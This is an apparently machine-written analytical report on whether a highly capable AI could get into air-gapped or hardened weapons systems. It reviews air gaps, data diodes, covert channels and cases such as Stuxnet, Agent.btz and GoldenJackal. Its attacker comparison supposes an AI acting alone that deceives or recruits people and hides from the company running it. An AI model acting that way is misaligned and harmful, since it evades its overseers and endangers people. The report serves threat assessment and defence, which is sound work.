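# Could a highly capable AI get into air-gapped or hardened weapons systems?

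## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Armed forces keep many of their most sensitive systems off the internet, where most hacking takes place. These include classified networks, mission-planning machines and many of the processors inside weapons. Engineers say such a system has an *air gap*, meaning that it has no network connection, wired or wireless, to less trusted networks. The reasoning is that an attacker who cannot send anything to a machine cannot take it over.

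Some writers on AI risk doubt that air-gapping or hardening a weapons system would keep out an AI much more capable than any human hacker. They argue that it might get in through stray radio signals, through a parts supplier, or by persuading someone who has a key. The stakes are highest for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry decisions to nuclear forces. Security engineers have studied all three routes for decades, so much of the claim can be tested without guessing what future machines could do.

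The weak form of the claim is that an AI could get some code or data across an air gap. A virus that reaches an isolated office computer on a memory stick would be enough, even if it did nothing and a scan found it the next morning. The strong form is that an AI could reliably cause a chosen military effect when it wanted, such as disabling a particular radar on a particular night. Nobody still disputes the weak form for state attackers, because Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010, got into an isolated Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. Arguments for the strong form often use evidence that supports only the weak one.

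### What an air gap is

Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and where data crosses "only manually, under human control". His example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person who carries a disk between them. Data therefore routinely crosses air gaps, but only by hand. Shirey's wording leaves out radio connections, although many devices now have a wireless chip. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied to a proposal to fix this by adding "or wirelessly", on a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for website certificates. The broader definition, which excludes wireless connections too, is the useful one for weapons. Under it, a missile that receives course corrections over a radio data link has no air gap at that link, even if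 it has no connection to the internet.

A *hardened* system is designed, tested and operated to resist a skilled attacker. The testing includes *red-team tests*, which are authorised attacks meant to find the system's weaknesses. Hardened systems are not always air-gapped, and air-gapped systems are not always hardened. A neglected machine in a locked room may have an air gap but no other protection, and a hardened system may be continuously connected to a network.

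An *indirect channel* is any path into or out of a system other than a network connection. Removable media, such as discs and memory sticks, are a common example. Other indirect channels are physical signals (radio, sound, light, heat), supply-chain compromise and insiders. *Supply-chain compromise* means tampering with hardware, software or updates before they reach the target. In this report, *insiders* are all people with authorised access, whether malicious, coerced, deceived or careless. *Infiltration* is getting code, data or false inputs into a protected system, and *exfiltration* is getting information out.

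### Getting in and signalling out

A computer that plans flight routes might sit in a locked room at an air base, with no network cable and no radio. Every Monday, a technician would bring it new maps and weather data on a disc.

Suppose that one Monday the disc also carries malicious code, and the computer runs it. The attacker has now *breached* the gap, which takes only one success, but does not know it. The code cannot report that it arrived, which version of the planning software it found, or whether the crew has noticed anything odd, and the attacker cannot send it a correction or an order. To communicate with the code, the attacker has to *bridge* the gap, which means keeping a channel open between the code and the outside, unnoticed, for as long as it is needed. The technician might carry a disc back out each week, or the code could make the machine give off a signal for a receiver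 within range to pick up.

A spy needs the bridge because stolen routes are worthless until they leave the room. A saboteur can sometimes manage without it, because code can carry its own instructions and act on a set date or when the computer detects a particular event. But the attacker must then make every choice in advance, using knowledge of the machine gathered elsewhere, so the code acts when the attacker guessed it would want it to, which is weaker than "when it wanted".

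Side channels and covert channels are often confused. A *side channel* is information that a device leaks unintentionally through physical effects such as radio emission, sound or power use. The planning computer's screen cable gives off faint radio waves whether or not anyone has tampered with the machine, and a good receiver nearby may be able to recover some information from them. A *covert channel* is a hidden path over which software already inside a system deliberately sends information. The official US definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *covert channel*, requires "two cooperating entities". That definition covers channels within a single system, and air-gap researchers have extended it to signals that leave the machine. The cooperation matters because it means one of the parties must already be inside.

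Stray signals therefore give an attacker no way into the planning computer. A side channel only lets information out, and a covert channel works only if the computer has already been breached. Signals do offer a way into equipment built to receive them, such as a radar or a satellite-navigation receiver. Feeding a radar a false signal is infiltration as the term is used here, even though it delivers no code.

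### The five conditions

The strong form will come true only if five conditions all hold. The computer at the air base can illustrate each one.

1. A path exists. The Monday disc is one. If the maps sat in permanent memory that nobody ever updated, the disc would not be.
2. The attacker can reach it. Somebody prepares that disc, on some other machine, in some other building. The attacker has to get to the person, the machine or the disc.
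3. What is sent is accepted. The computer may refuse any file without a valid digital signature, a mathematical seal that only the holder of a secret key can make.
4. It has the intended military effect. Code that crashes the planning software sends the crews back to paper charts. That is a nuisance, and a long way from steering an aircraft into the wrong airspace.
5. It is not caught in time. A navigator who checks the printed route against the map, and sees that it crosses a mountain, has ended the attack.

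The weak form of the claim requires only the first three. It is true even if the code crosses and runs but achieves nothing, or if the crew finds it an hour later.

Security engineers commonly draw this as an *attack tree*. As Shirey describes it, the attacker's goal is at the root and the ways to reach it branch out below. At an AND-node, the attacker must achieve every subgoal, while at an OR-node, one is enough. The five conditions form an AND-node, and the indirect channels form an OR-node beneath the first condition.

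Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. If the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each condition, assuming success at the ones before it, the weak form, with three conditions, has a probability of 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The strong form, with five, has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With even odds at each step, the figures fall to 12.5 and roughly 3 per cent. OR-nodes raise the attacker's chances. With twenty independent tries, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

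Neither calculation should be relied on too heavily. The attempts are seldom independent, because people who find one doctored disc will search all the others. Patience also helps the weak form of the claim more than the strong one, which requires an effect on demand rather than in some unpredictable month. But a single advantage can improve several conditions at once. An attacker who has stolen the design documents knows better what the machine will accept, what will do damage and what the crew checks, so multiplying five small, separately guessed probabilities may greatly understate the risk.

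### Three attackers

"An AI could break in" can refer to three kinds of attacker: a state using AI as a tool, a small group doing the same, or an AI acting on its own with only digital access. They differ most in their ability to do the things that an air gap makes difficult.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND on how AI companies might protect their research secrets, uses a scale of five attacker classes that RAND first published in 2024. The lowest class is one person with some professional expertise, a few days and up to $1,000, and the highest is the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The staff and money figures below for the state and the small group come from that scale. None of the five classes is an AI acting alone, so the last column is an inference from what "only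 digital access" implies.

| | State using AI | Small group using AI | AI alone, digital access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | The equivalent of 100 to 1,000 specialists, spies among them | About ten experienced professionals | Copies of itself, as many as it can find computing power for |
| Money for one operation | $10 million to $1 billion | Up to $1 million | What it can earn, steal or talk people into giving |
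| Physical reach | Agents, close access to the target, tampering with equipment | The members' own hands, perhaps one recruited insider | None, except through people or connected machines |
| Secret knowledge of the target | Stolen designs, intelligence files built up over decades | Little, unless an insider supplies it | What sits on networks it can enter, or what people let slip |

An older scale, made for military systems, sorts attackers into six tiers. It comes from *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Tiers I and II mostly exploit known flaws. Tiers III and IV find new ones and work through internet access. Tiers V and VI take years and spend billions of dollars to create flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. They do this by altering hardware or software at some point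 in its life and, at the top, by bribery, blackmail and getting physically close to the target. The step from Tier IV to Tier V is roughly the step across an air gap, and it depends far more on physical and human access than on skill with code.

An AI with only digital access doesn't fit neatly on this ladder, because it might have the technical skill of the top tier, or more, but only the middle tiers' means of delivery. To get further, it would have to get people to act for it, by hiring, persuading or deceiving them, or take over a networked machine whose output somebody later carries across the gap. If it is acting without permission, it must also hide from the company that runs it, which the other two attackers don't have to do.

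A small group probably gains the most from AI relative to its starting point, because AI can do the work of skilled staff the group cannot hire. A state already has such staff, so AI gives it speed and scale instead. A state also starts with better information. The Defense Science Board reported "staggering losses" of design data from the US Defense Department and its contractors, including details of which processes are automated and which ones a person controls. Because of these differences, evidence about one kind of attacker should be applied to another only with care. For example, a great power once planted altered parts in a rival's equipment, but this is not by itself evidence that an AI with an internet connection could do the same.

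### What "secure" and "could" leave out

Whether the planning computer is secure depends on who is attacking it. A stranger on the internet has almost no chance of getting in, while the technician with the disc might need an afternoon. A *threat model* states who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what must be protected, and "secure" has no definite meaning without one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their whole framework on what it would take to secure asset X against an adversary of capability Y. They describe even their strongest level of protection only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by leading states.

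Such hedging is normal in the field. Shirey quotes US government guidance that it is often "virtually impossible" to know exactly how secure a system is. The Defense Science Board treated cyber risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and found no credible way to reduce any of the three to zero. So "nothing is unhackable" is true, but it helps very little in deciding how worried to be about a given weapon.

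The word "could" has the same defect. *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020) suggests that air-gapped nuclear submarines could become more vulnerable to cheap, highly automated attacks while docked for maintenance. That is a reasonable suggestion about the first condition, since maintenance opens paths that a submerged boat lacks. But the paper attaches no cost, time or probability to it, so the sentence would be equally true if the attack took a small team a few days or a major power ten years.

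*Cyber Defense* (2013), a set of slides, describes a demonstration attack on a US Defense Department computer that had every patch and met every security rule. Two people broke into it in three days for $18,000. They found two ways to gain remote access and more than 25 ways to raise their privileges once inside. They set off none of the machine's own defences, whose software and licences alone cost millions of dollars a year. These details are specific enough to place the attack near the bottom of the RAND scale, since it cost a little more than the second class's $10,000 budget and took much less time than the several weeks that class has. But one successful demonstration doesn't establish a success rate, and this one doesn't carry over to an air-gapped machine. The attackers used a hijacked web page and an infected document. On the planning computer at the air base, the web page would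 never load and the document would have to wait for Monday's disc.

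## Air gaps and the paths that still cross them

An attacker who breaks into a networked computer can work from another continent, watch how the machine responds, and try again within minutes when something fails. An air gap removes these advantages, so each failure is a bigger setback. If a doctored disc crashes the planning computer at the air base, the attacker has to wait a week to send a better one, and by then the technician may be looking for the cause.

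Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, the head of the Indian Air Force, went further at a conference in Delhi. "Our networks are air-gapped, so people cannot do cyber attack on that," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*, and he named insiders as the remaining danger. That is roughly right, because somebody has to carry the data, but many of the carriers in the known cases seem not to have known they were helping an attacker.

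### What still goes in and out

An isolated computer would soon become useless if it never received anything new. Northern Tribe Security's *North Korea-Linked APT37 Expands into Air-Gapped Networks with “Ruby Jumper”* (2026) lists the ordinary traffic as files, patches, reports and logs, which staff move on removable media and through controlled transfer stations. These stations are computers where staff scan incoming media before copying anything across. They work only if people use them every time and the scanner recognises malicious files.

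Weapons have a few more paths across the air gap. Technicians plug in laptops and test sets to read fault codes and load software, and this equipment may be connected to other systems the rest of the time. Updates arrive already approved by the manufacturer, so tampering with them at the source is attractive to an attacker. Sensors have to take in whatever reaches them. A radar that ignored unexpected echoes would miss aircraft, so an outsider can always supply part of its input.

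The air base's Monday disc has a real counterpart. In Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*, a repost of a story from The Register, Henkel, who served as a junior member of the force, says crews preparing missions wrote a CD, put it into a classified system to finish the planning, and then carried it to the aircraft, where it supplied navigation data and information about threats. Later they used memory sticks. Because the same disc went into both the planning computer and the aircraft, it meets the first of the five conditions for both. It doesn't meet the third for the aircraft, because malware written for an office computer would not normally run on an aircraft's processors.

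Sometimes an attacker can cross an air gap through a network connection that the owner has discounted. In June 2026 the security company Sygnia described Operation Highland, in which a group linked to China spied on a large, unnamed organisation. The earliest traces dated from 2016. The French news report *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* (Clubic) calls the inner network "air-gapped", yet the intruders reached it without a memory stick. They took over internet-facing servers and used them to relay commands to a machine that could open sessions further in. *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, likewise describes the outer systems as stepping stones. Sygnia's Chen Tiktin, quoted by SecurityBrief UK, wrote that the attacker "had no direct path into" the network.

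The inner network had no air gap under the definition used here, so Operation Highland is poor evidence that attackers can cross one. It does strongly suggest that owners can mistakenly believe they have one. That mistake may be worse for a defender than a crossed air gap, since the intruders kept convenient remote access for nearly ten years.

### Data diodes and cross-domain devices

Carrying discs by hand is slow, and people make mistakes. Many organisations replace some of this work with a *data diode*, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. A common design uses an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver with no light source at the other, so no software fault can make the receiving end send a reply. Strictly speaking, a system with a diode no longer has an air gap, because data crosses without anyone carrying it.

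On an ordinary network, the receiver confirms each packet and the sender resends any that go missing. A diode blocks these confirmations, so even a legitimate sender has to add redundant data and often repeat whole files, and still cannot tell whether everything arrived. An attacker who sends something through the diode also cannot learn over that link whether it arrived or worked.

A diode's direction determines whether it protects secrecy or integrity (protection against unauthorised change). If it points into the planning computer's room, maps and weather data can come in, but nothing can leave through that link. This protects secrecy but not integrity, because a malicious file can enter as easily as a map. If the diode points out of the room, the room can send routes but receive nothing through that link. This protects integrity, but code that got in some other way could use the link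 to send secrets out.

Two old computer security models express this as rules about information flow. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the American research organisation MITRE, developed the first in 1973 to protect secrecy. In their model, nobody may read data above their own clearance or write data below it, so information can flow only from less secret to more secret places. A few years later Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules to protect integrity, so that a trusted program may not read less trusted data and an untrusted program may not write to more trusted places.

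No diode can satisfy both models for a system that is more secret and more trusted than everything outside it. The secrecy model forbids any flow of information out of the system, and the integrity model forbids any flow in. Any working link carries information in at least one direction, so it can guarantee secrecy or integrity but not both, and the system is guaranteed both only if it has no link.

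| Link between the room and the outside | Can secrets leave by it? | Can harmful data enter by it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Diode pointing in | No | Yes |
| Diode pointing out | Yes | No |
| Two diodes, one each way | Yes | Yes |
| Cross-domain device, both ways | If the filter fails | If the filter fails |

Many systems need to block data in only one direction. An intelligence archive mostly collects data, so a diode that only lets data in suits it. A power station may want to publish its output while accepting nothing from outside, which calls for a diode that only lets data out. The planning computer needs protection in both directions, because stealing or altering its routes could bring down an aircraft.

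Where data has to flow both ways, armed forces use *cross-domain devices*, or guards, which connect networks of different sensitivity and inspect whatever passes between them. A typical guard takes in a file, discards unexpected content, checks each remaining field against a rule, and builds a new file from the fields that pass. A person may have to approve the result. Designers often combine guards with diodes so that data must pass through the filter in one direction and cannot flow back around it.

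How well a guard can check data depends mainly on how simple the data is. A weather report might contain only a place, a time, a wind speed and a temperature, so a guard can accept only four numbers within plausible ranges, which leaves very little room for hidden code. A document with embedded pictures and fonts is much harder to check, and a software update is harder still, because the guard would have to determine what a program will do. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the mathematics of computation, implies that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program. Defenders instead check who signed the update, so security then depends on whoever holds the signing key.

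Even a perfect format check accepts false data that is correctly formatted, such as a wind speed of 20 knots when there is no wind. The guard is also a target, because it is a computer with software and two network connections.

In terms of the five conditions, a diode that only lets data in leaves the path in place but blocks any reply, which hinders spying more than sabotage. A simple filter affects the third condition more, because it limits what the system will accept.

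### The ESET study

The fullest public count of malware built to cross air gaps comes from the Slovak security company ESET (2021). Its researchers, led by Alexis Dorais-Joncas, compared 17 *frameworks* (sets of malicious programs that work together), which ESET said were all those known at the time. They drew on publications from more than ten organisations, spanning 15 years, and did some analysis of their own where technical details were unclear.

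ESET's researchers disagreed at first about what should count as air-gap malware. They settled on malware with a hidden, offline means of communication between an isolated system and the attacker, either in both directions or outward only. This definition excludes a virus that reached an isolated machine by accident, and a program that crossed the gap and broke something but sent nothing back.

All 17 frameworks used USB drives to carry data across the gap, attacked Windows computers, and served some form of espionage. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcuts or on files that Windows opened automatically from the drive. ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker signalling across a gap by radio, sound or light, although researchers have demonstrated many such methods in laboratories.

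The espionage finding is weaker than it looks because the study's definition included only frameworks that sent something out, which nearly guaranteed the result. Even Stuxnet, which is famous for sabotage, fits the definition, because it also collected information about industrial engineering projects on the machines it infected, according to SecurityWeek. The study therefore can't show that sabotage across air gaps is rare. The finding about USB drives is stronger, since the definition would have included frameworks that used any other carrier.

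ESET divided the frameworks into two kinds. Most were *connected*: the attacker first infected an internet-connected computer, often by email, and waited for someone to plug in a drive that would later be used on the isolated network. The rarer *offline* frameworks had no internet-connected part, and everything about them suggested that someone on site prepared the drive and carried the results away. An AI with only digital access could in principle run a connected framework by itself, but it would need a human helper for an offline one.

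A program ran on the isolated side only if a flaw let it run automatically, a user opened it by mistake, or an accomplice started it on purpose. About half the frameworks could only send information out, so their operators could not correct or redirect them after they crossed the gap. Most of the two-way frameworks accepted only a few commands, such as copying files that matched a pattern. Hackers therefore had much less freedom to explore than they would on a connected network.

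ESET classed every attacker as a well-resourced, persistent group of the kind that usually works for a state. Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* names DarkHotel and Sednit among the groups to which analysts had attributed frameworks with high confidence. Other attributions are less certain, and Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz (2022) separated the strong ones from the controversial ones in *Jumping the air gap*, a talk about the study. Three of the 17 frameworks are known only from Vault 7, a collection of leaked CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017, and nobody outside the agency had found a working copy of any of them.

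Finding a framework also doesn't prove that it succeeded. One of the 17, Ramsay, gathered documents into a hidden folder and could spread through removable drives. But Schneier reports in *Ramsay Malware* that ESET could not work out how the operators got the documents back from isolated systems. Ramsay may have had a part that nobody has found, or it may have been unfinished.

ESET advises removing or disabling USB ports where possible, cleaning drives before they reach the isolated side, preventing programs from running directly off a drive, keeping email off the connected machines that handle transfers, and inspecting isolated systems regularly. Its researchers argued that defenders should take these steps before worrying about exotic signals, because the steps would have disrupted the attacks that actually happened.

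### Two-way links on a memory stick

In 2024, ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had built, within five years, two toolsets for attacking isolated systems, which ESET considered unusual given the skill required. The report describes the group's attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019 and on a government body in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET could not tie the group to any state, though one phrase in the code hinted at Russian-speaking developers.

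The embassy toolset used memory sticks to pass programs and data slowly between an office computer and an isolated one. The infected office computer copied a program onto any stick plugged into it. ESET believes that the program was disguised as a folder so that a user would open it on the isolated computer. Once opened, the program wrote a description of that computer onto the stick. When the stick returned to the office computer, the description went to the attackers, who could choose further programs to send. The stick carried those across on its next trip, and they ran without any help from the user because the first program was already on the isolated computer to start them.

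The delay depends on how people use the stick. If the air base's technician carried one in and out every Monday, the attackers would learn on the first Monday what machine they had reached, send tools on the second, and get at most about 50 exchanges in a year. Each exchange would give a scanner or a curious technician another chance to detect the intrusion. That is tolerable for stealing an embassy's documents over several years, but far too slow for steering something during a battle.

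ESET never found out how GoldenJackal first got into either organisation. It also never saw the program that spread the embassy infection or the one that must have copied files from the isolated computer onto the stick. It inferred that both existed from the behaviour of the other parts and from the group's later tools.

In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered another espionage campaign that used Windows malware and removable media. It named the campaign Ruby Jumper and attributed it with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes one program that relays commands and stolen data through removable drives, and another that spreads by replacing a user's files on the drive with malicious shortcuts of the same names. The analysis shows what the tools were built to do, which is weaker evidence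 than a confirmed breach of an isolated network.

States are no longer the only ones whose malware can cross an air gap. According to VPN Central's *Advanced Crypto Mining Malware Targets Air-Gapped Systems*, the security company Trellix found criminal software in late 2025 that started from pirated office programs, spread through external drives, and used infected machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. A miner on an isolated computer earns its owners nothing because it cannot send back its results, so any such crossing is probably a by-product of the software copying itself to every drive it can reach. Still, it shows how little is needed to satisfy the weak form of the claim.

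### Infected sticks in two armies

The best-known military case is Agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that infected US military networks in 2008. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, gave the official account in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, that someone plugged the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that the code spread through US Central Command's classified and unclassified systems. The Pentagon temporarily banned memory sticks, and the episode helped persuade it to set up US Cyber Command.

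No one seriously disputes that the worm got onto classified systems, which the military keeps separate from the internet, but much of the rest of the story is disputed. There are several versions of where the drive came from. In one, somebody left it in a car park for a curious soldier to find. In another, Americans bought infected drives from local traders. Henkel's account supports the general practice. He told The Register that personnel bought drives in Kabul's markets, sometimes a hundred at a time, and according to the article, enemies of the US noticed and began supplying infected ones. The Russian title of Antipov (2026), *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, mentions both the shopping trip and "fourteen months" of Pentagon shame. The practice is plausible, but it doesn't establish where this particular drive came from.

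Investigators also disagree about who wrote the worm. In a 2016 report, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security attributed it to one or more Russian groups. ESET notes that some researchers have linked it to Turla, a group widely associated with Russian intelligence, but that others are not convinced. In 2010 *Wired* quoted people involved in the clean-up who doubted that the infection was a deliberate attack on the Pentagon. The worm could collect information and contact outside servers, but no public evidence shows that it got classified documents out of the isolated networks.

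If the doubters are right, the worm reached classified networks without anyone aiming it there. That would suggest the defences were weak, but it would be weak evidence of what a determined attacker can do. The incident also shows that malware can harm an armed force without affecting a weapon, because the clean-up took more than a year by the usual account and staff lost a tool they relied on.

Japan's army, the Ground Self-Defense Force, has since had a very similar accident. Cluley (2026), in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*, summarises an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei, based on leaked internal documents. The force received counterfeit memory sticks in March 2024, during earthquake relief work, and used them for nearly a year. In February 2025 someone at a regional headquarters near Osaka noticed a computer running slowly.

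Investigators found the same malware on six of eight memory sticks that Japan's army had received, according to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026). The army used memory sticks to bring outside data into its closed network, and the infection spread even though staff were required to scan the sticks on receipt and during use. 24 Канал's *Китайські флешки зламали військові системи японської армії*, a Ukrainian summary of Nikkei's reporting, says that the malware infected more than 50 of the nearly 480 computers that investigators checked. Newsweek says only that more than 50 computers had been connected to the infected drives. Both say that nearly half of these computers handled classified data, and CyberInsider reports that some served classified command-and-control operations.

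American specialists tied the malware to Chinese hackers, but the sticks look more like fraud than espionage. They were cheap fakes, sold as holding a terabyte, that held less than a quarter of that. Nikkei's journalists searched more than 8,400 customer reviews on Amazon and found 25 complaints about drives that arrived infected. Some experts therefore suspect that careless factories let the malware onto the drives. A Japanese official admitted anonymously that many controls had failed and that the force did not know why antivirus checks had not stopped the drives.

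The force said that no secrets leaked, because the virus could not send anything over the internet from isolated computers. But GoldenJackal's tools could get data out of an isolated machine on a memory stick that was later plugged into a connected one. An investigator would need to establish whether the Japanese malware could do the same, and whether any stick was moved from an isolated computer back to a connected one. The government was concerned enough about the wider problem to plan a nationwide survey of memory sticks in local government, according to Nakanishi (2026) in *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident*.

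The Japanese case meets only the first three of the five conditions, and apparently nobody was trying to meet them. The only known military effect was a slow computer, which led to the malware's discovery.

### Stuxnet and the five conditions

Stuxnet is the only publicly known case of code crossing an air gap and doing the physical damage its makers intended. It attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, which used thousands of centrifuges (tall, fast-spinning cylinders) to separate uranium for use as fuel or in weapons. Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

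Ordinary engineering work was the path across the air gap. The computers that ran the centrifuges had no internet connection, but engineers had to program and maintain the industrial controllers, and they carried project files in and out to do so.

The attackers needed people to reach that path. In a 2011 dossier on the malware, Nicolas Falliere and two colleagues at the security company Symantec traced the later versions to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The Russian company Kaspersky named the five in 2014, and most of them supplied industrial automation. The attackers could infect these firms and wait for somebody to carry the code onward. David Sanger of *The New York Times* wrote in 2012 that the operation also used both spies and unwitting helpers with access to the plant. Citing anonymous sources, Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News in 2019 that Dutch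 intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer who supplied information and helped get an early version inside.

Stuxnet had to run on Windows computers before it could get its code onto the controllers it targeted. The Hindustan Times, drawing on Symantec's work, reports that it used a flaw that let it start from an infected drive without anyone launching it. It also carried valid digital signatures, made with signing keys stolen from two legitimate companies. The controllers took instructions from the engineering software without checking who had written them, so malware that controlled the software could also control the machines.

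The fourth condition, the intended effect, probably took most of the effort. The code was written for a plant with specific features, including centrifuges in groups of 164, the number that Natanz used. It did no damage anywhere else. Falliere and his colleagues estimated that five to ten core developers, plus testers and managers, might have needed six months, and concluded that the attackers would have needed a copy of the industrial equipment to test on. Sanger's sources also described a program that first mapped the plant's electronic workings and sent back the results, and a replica with centrifuges of the same type, which the United States had obtained when Libya gave up its nuclear programme.

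A skilled team of modest size could write the code. The stolen design knowledge, the engineer inside the plant and the hall of real centrifuges are much harder to get, and more programming talent, whether from people or an AI, would not have supplied them directly. It might have reduced the need for them, for instance by allowing better simulation, but nobody has shown by how much for a machine with physical quirks that even its operators understood poorly.

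The attackers also designed the worm to avoid discovery. In his 2013 analysis *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control, found that an early version, which interfered with gas valves, recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and played them back to the control room in a loop while the attack ran. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed at long intervals. Langner argued that the attackers could have destroyed far more equipment at once but chose to wear it out slowly, so that Iranian engineers would blame bad parts or themselves. Development had begun by about 2005, and a version was circulating by 2007, but it was June 2010 before a small Belarusian security company found the worm, which had by then spread to computers well outside the plant.

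By then Stuxnet had done some damage. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security concluded from inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, though centrifuges of this type often broke anyway. Iran kept producing enriched uranium through 2010, and estimates of the delay to its programme range from about two years to almost nothing.

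So Stuxnet satisfied all five conditions for a time, and it comes closer than any other public case to the strong form of the claim. But its makers could not control its timing after they released it, only write a schedule into the code beforehand. That was enough at Natanz, where the same machines ran day and night for years and the exact date of the damage mattered little. An attacker who wants to blind a radar on the night of a raid will seldom know the date of the raid when they send the code.

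### What the known cases leave uncounted

These cases are known only because somebody found them, sometimes many years later. SecurityWeek notes that a copy of USBStealer, another of ESET's 17, dates from 2005, and that researchers first described it publicly in 2014. GoldenJackal's embassy tools took five years to become public, and Operation Highland took about ten. ESET says one reason is that security companies discover malware largely through reports their products send automatically, and isolated computers send none.

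If researchers have found half of all frameworks, the 17 known ones imply a total of 34. If they have found a tenth, the total is 170. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it probably differs by method. A connected framework leaves half of itself on an office computer, where antivirus software may catch it. An accomplice who carries a drive in and out leaves much less behind, and nobody is looking for traces of a method that no one has thought of. So the finding that all 17 used USB drives partly reflects which attacks are easiest to find.

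Unreported failures bias the record in the other direction, making attempts look more likely to succeed than they are. When a scanner stops an infected USB stick at a transfer station, the organisation seldom publishes a report, and the attacker never does. Without knowing how many attempts failed, nobody can use these cases to work out whether a given attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success or a 50 per cent one. The cases do prove that crossing an air gap is possible, and that states have repeatedly thought it worth the trouble over two decades.

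Weapons also differ greatly from these targets. Nearly all of the known attackers worked, or probably worked, for states, and nearly all of the victims used Windows computers in offices or industrial plants. Sabotaging a weapon seems harder than spying on an embassy, where copying almost any interesting file is a success. A saboteur has to change one particular function in a machine that may run unusual software and stay switched off for months. But planning computers and maintenance laptops can resemble the office machines in these cases quite closely, and the Japanese infections reached systems of that general kind.

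There is no public case of malware crossing an air gap and disabling a weapon, but this is only mildly reassuring, because both sides would have reason to keep such an attack secret. The attacking state would want to use the method again, and the victim would not want its enemies to know which weapon had failed. Government weapons tests, in which the defenders invite the attack, are less affected by this secrecy.

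## Electromagnetic, acoustic and optical channels

Radio waves, sound and light can cross an air gap without anyone carrying a disc or memory stick, so people who doubt that an air gap would stop a very capable AI often point to them. Researchers have used all three to send data out of isolated computers, and have also used heat, magnetic fields and the mains supply. In nearly all of these experiments, they had already put their own software on the computer and had a receiver close by, usually within a few metres.

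### Why computers give off signals

Any wire carrying a changing current acts as a small aerial. Each time a computer switches a current on or off, the wire emits a brief radio impulse, as Markus Kuhn explained in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, a 2006 survey from the University of Cambridge. The shorter the impulse, the wider the band of frequencies it covers. An impulse lasting a billionth of a second spreads most of its energy between zero and a billion hertz (cycles per second), so an eavesdropper can listen in any part of that band that broadcasters aren't using.

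Screens are the easiest target because a computer sends the whole picture down the screen cable 60 or more times a second, and the picture may not change for minutes. An eavesdropper can average these copies to strengthen the picture relative to random noise, which partly cancels out. According to Kuhn's *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, averaging N copies multiplies the ratio of signal power to noise power by N. A hundred copies, which take less than two seconds to collect, improve the ratio a hundredfold, or by 20 decibels (dB), since every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. Averaging doesn't help with a password that someone types only once and that never appears on the screen.

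Computers also give off sound from their fans and flickering light from their indicators. A busy processor gets warmer and draws more current, which changes the magnetic field around it. Software controls how hard the processor works and how fast the fans spin, so malicious software can use either one to transmit data.

### Distance, noise and data rate

In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. A receiver ten times further away gets a hundredth of the power, a loss of 20 dB. Walls weaken the signal further. Kuhn cites measured losses of about 4 dB for a double plasterboard wall, 7 dB for a wall of 20-centimetre concrete blocks, and 5 to 45 dB for whole buildings. The magnetic field of a small source fades much faster. Its strength falls with the cube of the distance and its power with the square of that, so a receiver ten times further away gets only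 a millionth of the power.

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how fast anyone can send data over a noisy channel without errors:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the highest possible rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the frequency band) in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Suppose a channel has a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and a signal 100 times stronger than the noise at a distance of one metre. The formula then gives these limits:

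| Distance | Radio signal in open space | Magnetic field of a small source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 6,658 bits a second | 6,658 bits a second |
| 10 m | 1,000 bits a second | One bit every 7 seconds |
| 100 m | 14 bits a second | One bit every 80 days |

Better decoding can bring an attacker closer to these limits, but only more signal, less noise or more bandwidth can raise them. A better aerial can raise them by collecting more signal. Kuhn calculated that a cluster of ordinary aerials small enough to hide behind a window would collect about 40 times as much power from the target as a single aerial that receives equally from all directions, but someone would have to put the cluster there.

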